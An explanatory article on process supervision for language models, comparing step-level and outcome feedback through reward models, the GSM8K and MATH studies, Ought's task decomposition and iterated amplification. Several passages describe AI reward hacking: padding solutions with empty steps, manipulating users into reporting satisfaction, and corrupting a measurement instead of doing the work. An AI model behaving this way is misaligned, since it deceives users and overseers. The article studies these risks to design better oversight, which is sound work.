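# Process supervision: what it means to oversee a model's steps and not only its results

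## How a model is trained, and where feedback can enter

Process supervision means giving a machine-learning system feedback on the steps it takes to do a task, and not only on the result. Outcome supervision uses only the final result, such as whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) contrasts rewarding each correct step of reasoning with rewarding only the correct final answer. Nearly all recent work on the subject concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, so it helps to know how developers train them.

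### From raw text to a working model

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start as random values. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a very large body of existing text through the model and adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. This next-token training needs no human labels, because the text already contains the right answer at every position. The result is a base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models are generally not yet suitable for practical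 use. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations deals with much of this. People, or stronger models, write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the base model on them. The objective is almost the same as in pretraining. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for both stages as a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token given everything before it, and only the data differ. If a demonstration includes the steps leading to its answer, the training covers each token of those steps too.

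In reinforcement learning, the language model generates its own answers instead of learning to copy example answers. A scoring method gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a key or running tests. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, places the rise of this kind of training between 2023 and 2025, with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Since 2024, developers have applied the same method to agents, which browse the web, call tools and edit code over many turns.

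A current model goes through all of these stages and a few more. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model that was first pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. It was then trained on about 100 billion tokens chosen for science and reasoning, then on demonstrations, then on human-style preferences, and then with reinforcement learning on following instructions. In the last step, teacher models supplied a training signal on text that the model had generated. Feedback enters at each of these stages and takes a different form at nearly all of them.

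### Reward models and whole-response feedback

Many tasks have no answer key. For example, no program can check whether a letter of condolence is good. So developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a second model on the choices. This second model, called a reward model, takes a request and an answer and returns a score, which reinforcement learning can use in place of a human verdict.

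The standard recipe, as set out by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A 2-point lead raises that chance to about 88% for the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Some developers, including Liu and colleagues, leave out the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of responses.

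Whole-response feedback is one rating or comparison for a complete answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the research organisation Ought, treats such comparisons as feedback on outcomes. That description is fair for a summary or a short reply, where the text is the whole result. It fits less well when the answer includes working, because a careful rater may mark the answer down for a mistake in the working. Even then, the feedback is a single preference, with no record of which line led to it.

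A reward model can also score each step of a solution, in which case it is called a process reward model. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. Many outcome reward models still output a score after every token, but this doesn't necessarily mean that each token has been judged separately. Lambert explains that during training, every token in a solution gets the same label, copied from the final answer. A wrong line in a solution that ends correctly is therefore labeled "correct".

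### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. *Process Oversight*, a chapter in a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, explains it using chess. A player who makes a long run of apparently good moves and then loses cannot tell from the result alone which move lost the game, or which moves were excellent and should be played again.

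Some of the most common training methods for language models hardly attempt an answer. One of them is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The algorithm samples several answers to the same question and scores each. It then compares each answer with its group, using a formula that Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, give as follows:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

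Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes all of them more likely and a negative one makes them all less likely, whatever each contributed. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. It can work partly because good steps appear more often in answers that succeed, so with enough samples some of the noise averages out.

The problem gets worse as outputs get longer. Zhang estimates that a solution to a school word problem takes around 500 tokens, and a solution to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. An agent may take 10 to 100 turns or more and use several hundred thousand tokens. If it makes one wrong tool call on the third turn and the task fails, training penalizes dozens of sound later actions as much as the mistake. Feedback on individual steps is one obvious remedy, but somebody has to supply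 it.

### Three boxes of pens

A small example shows what each kind of feedback detects. Three boxes hold 12 pens each. Six pens are broken, and 5 pupils share the rest equally. How many pens does each pupil get?

The sound solution is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30, then 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Now suppose that a model produces this instead:

1. 3 × 12 = 35
2. 35 − 6 = 30
3. 30 ÷ 5 = 6

The first line is one too low, and the second is one too high, since 35 − 6 is 29. The two mistakes cancel, so the answer is right.

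Outcome supervision gives the flawed solution the same full reward as the sound one because its final answer, 6, matches the reference answer. Under GRPO, a group of four answers might contain the sound solution, the flawed one and two that end in a wrong number. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score −1, as in Ding and colleagues' work, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so every token in the flawed solution gets an advantage of +1, including the "35". Training on this problem therefore makes the false product more likely. On most other problems, the same slip would make the answer wrong and lower the reward, so outcome supervision usually discourages bad arithmetic. It fails to do so when the final answer is still correct despite the error.

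Step labels catch the mistake, but which lines get blamed depends on the labelling rule. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to find the first major mistake. They then labelled every step before it correct, and that step and everything after it incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, supervised only up to the first incorrect step and gave no feedback beyond it. Applied to the pens, the rules come out like this:

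| Line | Taken on its own | Rule of Uesato and colleagues | Rule of Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 35 | wrong | incorrect | incorrect |
| 35 − 6 = 30 | wrong | incorrect | no label |
| 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | right | incorrect | no label |

The division in the last line is correct, but one rule marks the line incorrect because it builds on an earlier error. Neither rule shows that the second line contains a new error.

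In the opposite case, the model writes 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30, then 30 ÷ 5 = 5. Outcome supervision would penalise all three lines equally, while step labels would mark the first two correct and the third wrong. Whole-response feedback falls somewhere in between. A rater who notices the 35 in the earlier example will probably prefer the sound solution, but a rater who skims to the end has no reason to prefer either.

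Right answers with bad working are common, even if two errors that cancel so neatly may look contrived. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ones found in a small model's output. In some, the error doesn't affect the answer: the model finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. In others, a correct expression appears with no derivation. The pens example is a numerical coincidence, as is a solution that "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets the correct answer, 1/4.

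In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24, or about one in six, contained a reasoning error. Ding and colleagues tested three older models on mathematics problems and found flawed reasoning in between 20% and 40% of the solutions with correct answers. When they trained a model with outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

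These rates are uncertain. Ding and colleagues used another language model to find the flaws, so its mistakes affect their figures. Deciding whether a step is wrong can also be much harder than checking 3 × 12. Yeadon and colleagues used both physicists and a debate between models, and the two methods agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained any error. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

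### What people mean by the term

Earlier work varies in what it means by "process" and "supervision", as Reppert and colleagues remark. For example, Uesato and colleagues count fine-tuning on written-out solutions as a process-based method, although nobody grades the steps that the model itself produces. Lightman and colleagues use "process supervision" to mean feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, and in their experiments they use that feedback to train a reward model.

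Even specialists can be confused about what the term means. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, reports that it took a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, meant by it. Byrnes had assumed that the proposal must limit how much hidden computation a system does between visible steps, but Karnofsky's version has no such limit. It would allow a system to think for five hours, with no human able to follow any of it, and then propose sending an email, provided the system had no contact with the outside world while it was thinking. Byrnes adds that two researchers at Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, seem to mean something else by the term.

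Four views recur:

- On the view behind most of the experiments, process supervision means labelling each step of a solution as right or wrong and training on the labels.
- For Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), it means reducing a long task to short subtasks that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and judge each of them.
- On Karnofsky's view, which now also goes by the name MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), an overseer judges a proposed action before anyone carries it out, and what happens afterwards never feeds back into training.
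- On the broadest reading, any training signal that reaches every token is process supervision, and ordinary next-token training would then qualify.

The labels "narrow" and "broad" help keep these apart, though they are not established terms. Narrow process supervision splits a task into steps that an overseer, whether a person, a model or both, can understand, judge and correct. Reppert and colleagues come close to this when they define process supervision by its reliance on "human-understandable intermediate steps". Broad process supervision is any training signal that reaches the intermediate parts of an output, whether or not anyone can read or correct them. For example, if a pretraining corpus contains a flawed solution to the pens problem, next-token training trains the model to reproduce every token of it, including the "35".

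These schemes differ mainly in what unit is judged, what the judge sees, and what can be corrected and when. The unit may be a token, a line of reasoning, a subtask, a proposed action or the whole response. Someone who marks the line 3 × 12 = 35 sees the written line, but not the computation inside the model that produced it. A checker who stops the solution at that line prevents the next line from building on 35, while a label added a week later can only be used to train the model for future solutions. Reppert and colleagues give a longer list, which also includes who supervises, for what purpose, and whether the right answer is available.

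| Scheme | Unit | What the judge sees | What can change, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | final answer | the answer and a key | the model, after the full solution |
| Whole-response feedback | complete answer | the answer, with any working it includes | the model, after the full answer |
| Step labels | line of reasoning | the written steps | the model, in later training; the solution itself only if checking happens as it is written |
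| Task decomposition | subtask | the subtask's input and output | a bad output, before the next subtask uses it |
| Approval of proposed actions | proposal | the proposal, before it has any results | the action, before it happens, and the model in later training |
| Next-token training | token | no separate judge; existing text sets the target | the model, during training |

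## Labelling each step of a solution as right or wrong

Most experiments on process supervision use step labels, and the case for them is strongest on hard problems. If nearly every attempt at a problem fails, a model learns very little from being told that another attempt failed. Step labels also show how far the attempt got before it went wrong. For a ten-line solution, an answer check has two possible results, while the position of the first mistake has eleven, since it could be on any of the ten lines or there could be no mistake. Lightman and colleagues believe that step labels did so well in their experiments because they make credit assignment easier.

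### From marks to a score

First, a model called the generator writes solutions. People can only mark steps if they can tell where each one ends, so Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to start a new line for every step. Labellers then marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also made progress towards the answer. Anything else was negative. The labellers could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route.

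Developers use these marks to train a process reward model, which is usually a language model itself. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and after each line it outputs a probability that the line is correct. The usual training target is the position of the first wrong line, because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, it can be unclear what "correct" means for a line that builds on a mistake.

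To compare whole solutions, the developers need one number for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ is the probability for the first line and T is the number of lines. If each probability is the chance that a line is right given that the earlier lines are, the product is the chance that the solution contains no mistake.

Take the three boxes of pens again, with invented probabilities:

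| Solution | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, answer 6 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Two mistakes that cancel, answer 6 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| Slip in the last line, answer 5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Checking the final answer cannot distinguish the first two solutions, but here the sound one scores about 130 times as high as the flawed one. The same probabilities also help locate mistakes. In the last solution, the chance that the first error is in line 3 is 0.98 × 0.97 × (1 − 0.03), or about 92%. The figures for lines 2 and 3 of the flawed solution are less reliable, because a model trained only on steps up to the first mistake has not been trained on the steps after it. This hardly affects the solution's score, since the 0.04 already makes the product small.

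Multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. Five steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.90, while twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids this, but when Lightman and colleagues tried both, they solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

There are two main ways to use the score. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N solutions to a problem and the program returns the one with the highest score. The generator doesn't change. The other way is to train the generator on the scores, and then the method of combining them matters more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the process reward for a solution as the sum of its step rewards. A sum has the opposite bias from a product, because a model can add "30 is more than 5" and "so there are enough pens to go round" and collect nearly a full point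 for each. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) warns of this kind of reward hacking, in which a model pads its work with long but empty steps, and describes a proposed remedy that replaces the sum with a reward based on the minimum.

### School word problems

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, training on 7,118 and testing on 1,319. All their systems started from the same 70-billion-parameter base model.

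The study measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems for which a system gives the wrong answer. It also measured trace error, which is the share of solutions *with the right answer* that contain at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters. Trace error excludes solutions with wrong answers because those are easy to catch by other means. A teaching program can discard a solution that ends in the wrong number, but it needs another way to detect faulty reasoning that ends in the right one. One of the study's systems calculated that Tyrion uses 6 face masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and arrived at the correct total of 12 for two days.

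Uesato and colleagues compared several kinds of training. In the most outcome-based one, the model used a prompt with five worked examples to write 96 solutions to each training problem, then trained on those that reached the right answer. They repeated this for several rounds and treated it as a form of reinforcement learning. The main process-based alternative was fine-tuning on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. They classed this as process-based because a worked solution supplies every step as a target, which takes hundreds of tokens per problem, while the outcome method needs only the one to four tokens of the final answer.

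They also trained an outcome reward model on final answers and a process reward model on human step labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and were asked to find the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained false information, or if no correct solution was possible without undoing it. The reward models were then used to choose among 96 sampled solutions or to provide the signal for further training. For step-level training, the system generated 96 candidates for each line, kept the one with the highest score and continued from it. The model was then trained on the resulting solutions.

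Here are the results for all ten systems whose reasoning the raters checked, in per cent:

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then final-answer training | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Worked solutions, then final-answer training | majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Prompt, then final-answer training | outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
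| Worked solutions, then final-answer training | outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Worked solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions | process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Prompt, then training on outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Worked solutions, then training on outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Worked solutions, then training on process reward model | process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

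People usually cite the study for the finding in the first two rows. Models trained with outcome feedback got nearly as many answers right as those trained with process feedback (23.5% error against 22.3%), but their reasoning was much worse (19.8% trace error against 11.4%). The same pattern appears when an outcome reward model picks the solution, with answer error of 16.6% against 14.8% and trace error of 12.4% against 4.4%.

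In both of those comparisons, though, the process-supervised models were fine-tuned on worked solutions. Comparing the two reward models tests step labels more directly, and the difference there is small. For models that had learned from worked solutions, replacing the outcome reward model with the process one lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%. When those models were also trained against the reward models, the outcome version did slightly better on both measures. None of these small differences means much, because the raters checked 200 solutions for each system and often disagreed. The 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one rater's objection is enough to count as an error. The study therefore gives good evidence that learning from worked solutions improves reasoning, but very little evidence that human step labels train a better reward model than answer labels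 do.

Uesato and colleagues offer an explanation for the near tie. Their outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. In effect, it had learned something close to step checking. They suspect this is because recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps usually spoil the answer. Elsewhere a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

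### Competition problems

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried again with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They used MATH, a benchmark of problems well beyond grade-school level, and fine-tuned all their large models from the base version of GPT-4. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, compared with the 9,856 step labels Uesato and colleagues had.

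Most of the solutions in PRM800K were chosen because they end in a wrong answer. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the right one, although 73% of the individual steps are correct. The researchers repeatedly retrained their process reward model and showed labellers the wrong-answer solutions that it scored highest. The model had evidently missed at least one mistake in each of these, so a label was sure to be informative. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions in roughly this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

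Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first mistake, as in the pens example, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution. If the solution is wrong, both show that there is a mistake, but the step labels also show where the first one is.

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model's top choice had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote among the answers. The process model led at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model became slightly worse with more samples, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly.

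A process reward model can sometimes pick out a correct solution even when very few attempts succeed. In one example, the task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator does correctly about once in a thousand tries. Roughly two of 1,860 attempts would be correct, far too few to win a vote, but the process reward model ranked a correct one first. The researchers chose this example because it is impressive, and they also published failures. In one failure, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counts five ways for the bags to end up with the same colours they started with, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either. The reward model accepted the mistake.

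In the large comparison, the outcome model learned from 100 random solutions to each problem, a training set about ten times as large as PRM800K and chosen in a different way, so the labels weren't the only difference. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they were. They used models pretrained with about 200 times less compute, and the large process reward model replaced human labellers. It labelled either each step up to the first mistake or the solution as a whole, which counted as correct only if every step did. A third set of labels came from checking final answers. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's whole-solution labels also worked noticeably better than answer checks, presumably because solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning were labelled wrong.

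This is the best evidence for step labels in either study. The same large model judged the same solutions for both sets of labels, so the advantage of step labels over single verdicts must come from showing where the first mistake is. The evidence is weaker because that model was trained on step labels, and human labellers make different mistakes. No one ran the controlled comparison with human labellers because it would have cost too much.

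Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on recent exam questions, which the generator could not have seen in pretraining. Each model chose from 100 solutions to each question. The table gives the percentage of questions solved:

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
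| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The process model scores highest on every test, and the outcome model does worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams. However, the tests have few questions, and on AP Physics the process model beats the vote by only two. Physics and chemistry problems are also similar to the training problems, so the tests cover only a modest change of subject, as the researchers acknowledge.

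### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome feedback led to similar answers, but Lightman and colleagues found that process feedback was clearly better. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of step labels. In their small-scale experiment, a reward model trained on a few step-labelled solutions performed about as well as one trained on many answer-labelled solutions, and step labels did better when the amounts were equal.

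The earlier study fits that description. Its outcome reward model was trained on 96 solutions to each training problem, roughly 680,000 in total, while its process reward model had 1,560 labelled solutions. A tie under those conditions is quite a good result for step labels, but the comparison somewhat overstates their value. Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they started the process model from the parameters of the finished outcome model, so it also benefited from the 680,000 solutions.

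The studies also compared different things. The well-known 2022 tie was between training on worked solutions and training on final answers, while the 2023 result compares two ways of labelling data for a reward model. Lightman and colleagues scored only final answers and did not measure trace error, so their study cannot confirm or contradict the earlier finding about reasoning.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not train the generator with its reward models. The generator learned to write one step per line and then stayed fixed, and the experiments tested only how well a reward model picks from its output. OpenAI's announcement makes this unclear, because it describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and says that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. No generator in the study received such a reward, so the claim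 that step labels keep a model's reasoning readable was a prediction.

A reward model that is good at selecting solutions may still be a poor guide for training. Among 1,860 ordinary solutions, a few wrong ones will score well. A generator trained on those scores will move towards whatever scores well, including any mistake that the reward model habitually misses, such as the miscounted balls. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that a reward model can classify the steps in a fixed test set accurately and still fail badly when it guides search or reinforcement learning, because the solutions it then scores differ from those it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues did train a generator on step scores and got no better results than with outcome scores, but they had few labels. Neither study shows that a large supply of human step labels makes a better problem-solver. Later work has tested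 step rewards in training mostly with automatic labels.

### What human labels cost

Checking an answer against a key takes almost no effort, but PRM800K needed people who could follow competition mathematics to make about 11 judgements for every solution. Before the main phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The researchers also tested labellers with hidden questions during the work. The project collected nearly 1.1 million labels, and about 800,000 remained after the researchers removed test items and solutions that labellers could not finish.

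Annotators needed careful screening even for grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidates, then discarded all the work of four who disagreed too often with the others, which removed 21% of the training labels. Both teams also tried asking annotators to write better steps, but gave this up. The corrections were hard to specify and to check, and at OpenAI the solutions produced this way often made one reasonable remark after another without making progress.

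Labellers save work by stopping at the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues also have a good argument that step labels need not take much more work than outcome labels where no answer key exists. To check whether a proof is correct, a person has to read it until they find a mistake or reach the end, and by then they know where the first mistake is, if there is one. Step labels therefore add the most work where outcomes are easiest to check.

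A harder limit is people's ability to judge the steps. The annotators in the 2022 study, who worked on problems for schoolchildren, usually agreed on where a wrong solution first went wrong. When they had to say whether a solution with the *right* answer contained a mistake, they agreed 87% of the time, but much of that agreement could have come from chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.34. Zheng and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow with harder tasks, until labellers reject valid steps they cannot follow and so limit the model to their own level.

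By late 2026, developers had largely turned to automatic step labels and were applying process reward models well beyond mathematics. Reliable labels were still "a central bottleneck", according to Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*. Some systems now do without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that learned from 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome. It beat every other trained process reward model in the comparison at finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution.

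### What counts as a step outside mathematics

Critics of step labelling object that only mathematics comes in neat steps. Even in mathematics, the steps are neat partly because Lightman and colleagues had to train their generator to write them that way. A current model's long reasoning trace may include a guess that the model withdraws twenty lines later. Under the first-mistake rule, labelling stops at the bad guess, so the correction gets no credit.

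Steps are even harder to label in computer code, where a line that sets a running total to zero is right or wrong depending on the loop below it. Zheng and colleagues explain that scoring every line adds noise and splits connected logic, while scoring only whole functions loses much of the detail that made step labels attractive. Most systems split the text at line breaks or other markers, and a reward model may then give good work a low score because the split fell in an awkward place.

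DeepSeek's developers tried process reward models early in their work on R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of the project's history, gives two of their reasons: a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning, and an intermediate step is hard to judge. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested splitting reasoning by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, combined with several kinds of step reward. None of these combinations gave the models a useful training signal. Any plausible reward was specific to its task, and one that suited linear algebra differed greatly from one for logical inference. The experiments varied both the rewards and the step boundaries, so bad boundaries may not be the main cause of the failure. The tasks were also part of mathematics or close to it, which suggests that the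 difficulty can arise even there.

Many tasks outside mathematics also divide naturally into steps. An agent that operates a computer acts one click or keystroke at a time. *PRO-CUA* (2026) treats each proposed action as a step, and a reward model checks whether it fits what is on the screen, avoids repetition and helps with the task. Earlier systems often rewarded an action only if it matched what an expert had done, so an equally good alternative received no reward. A single click can be too small a unit, however. Opening a calendar, choosing a month and choosing a day are all parts of setting a date. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) therefore groups an agent's actions by the subgoal they serve, and scores both the group and each action in it.

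In *FaithMed* (2026), a step is one round of thinking and acting by a model that searches for medical evidence. A judge assesses each step by criteria that depend on what the model is doing. The judge assesses the opening step on how well it frames the question, and a search on how it looks for evidence. Once the model has found something, the judge also considers how critically the model reads the evidence and how it applies that evidence to the case. Related systems cover web navigation and software engineering, and *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) extends the approach to data analysis.

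Step scores can improve results in such areas. Deng and colleagues had three fairly small models rewrite their answers from the weakest step onwards. Average scores on six benchmarks, which included code, general knowledge, instruction following and logic, rose by 4.5 to 4.8 points over a single attempt. Some of the gain comes from simply trying again, but the method also beat the best competing use of extra computation by 1.2 to 1.9 points. The step scores measured something like confidence, though, and came from signals inside the models rather than from anyone labelling the steps right or wrong.

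That difference matters more than the choice of boundaries. A line of arithmetic is wrong whatever comes after it, but whether a click is useful depends partly on what the agent does next, so a judge who approves it is making a forecast. The labels in both mathematical studies already involved a little forecasting, since Lightman and colleagues asked whether a step made progress and Uesato and colleagues asked whether it ruled out a correct solution. Outside mathematics, forecasts can make up most of the label.

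The objection therefore leaves step labelling possible in other fields, but someone has to choose the unit and write the criteria again for each kind of task. This is practical for computer use, where the actions are discrete, and for medicine, which has established standards for weighing evidence. It is much harder for a business strategy or a piece of historical interpretation, where two competent readers may disagree about whether a paragraph is wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey that otherwise favours step-level feedback, lists this ambiguity and the cost among its remaining problems.

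## Breaking a task into steps that people can check

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for a narrow form of process supervision in which the steps are chosen in advance, as small tasks that make sense on their own. Step labels, by contrast, divide up whatever text a model writes. Stuhlmüller and Byun define a process-based system as one with "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". They define an outcome-based system as one with end-to-end optimisation, in which training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result.

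They describe a spectrum between these and expect most real systems to fall somewhere along it. Take a system that answers questions:

- At the outcome end, developers train one neural network to turn questions into answers.
- At the process end, they train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts from the results and shorten long answers. Each network learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own job.
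- In the middle, they keep the separate networks but train the query writer on ratings of the final answer. Ought gives WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web, as an example.

Suppose someone asks a model whether iron supplements would help them, and the model searches the web for an answer. Under process supervision, an overseer can tell whether a search query is sensible without knowing the answer. In a system partway between process and outcome supervision, training favours any query that leads to highly rated answers, even if it works by finding persuasive pages instead of reliable ones.

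Dividing a system into parts with sensible names doesn't guarantee that people can check what each part does. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network to represent the position, one to predict how a move changes it and one to choose moves. But training tunes all three together to win games, so the second network doesn't have to describe the game in a form that people can read.

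### Ought's two arguments

Stuhlmüller and Byun first argue that process supervision can work for tasks with no measurable outcome. A developer who wants to train a model on 30-year forecasts can't wait 30 years for each score. Much policy and theoretical research has the same problem. Outcomes are plentiful for tasks like keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations, so training on outcomes will tend to make AI better at those tasks.

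People already trust some results before they see them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. For the iron question, Ought sketches a literature review in which the reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial and has a low risk of bias. The reviewer then discards the papers that fail and combines the rest. Someone can check each of these judgements today, long before anyone finds out whether the supplements helped.

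The other argument is about safety. Any practical outcome measure will sometimes give high scores to results that only look good. A capable enough system trained to raise the score may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Developers can avoid creating this incentive if they never train the components on the final score and instead choose each one because they have good reason to think it does its own job.

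Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction", which is too strong, because a network that learns from human feedback on its search queries can still learn to write queries that merely look good to the rater. The method does give the rater something smaller to judge, which leaves less room for a hidden problem. Unlike Karnofsky, Stuhlmüller and Byun also want to limit how much unreadable computation happens inside each component. They present all of this as reducing the risk, and accept that some outcome-based training will remain.

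### Amplification and factored cognition

Ought took much of this from Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI, who was working on how people could train a system to do tasks that no person can do or judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out a method called iterated amplification:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into subquestions.
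2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly, and the cycle starts again with the improved model.

At first the copies of the model are useless, so the model learns to answer only questions that the person could answer alone. Once its answers to those questions are good enough, they can serve as parts of answers to slightly harder questions, without anyone supplying an answer key at any stage.

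One of the test tasks used a scrambled list in which each of 64 items points to another. One question might be which item you reach by following five pointers from item *x*. The splitter asks the model where two pointers lead from *x*, then asks where two more lead from there, and looks up the last one. The model only has to answer two-pointer questions correctly. Learning the five-pointer answers then makes it more useful for answering ten-pointer questions.

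On five toy tasks of this kind, Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It also needed far less expert input, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitter for each task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But the splitter was a hand-written program rather than a person, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

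The finished model answers in one go, without the separate steps, and its internal method may look nothing like the way tasks were split up in training. Christiano and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, because solving the parts separately is often much less efficient. But it is a serious drawback for an overseer, who could check how the training answers were produced but can't check how the finished model reaches its own.

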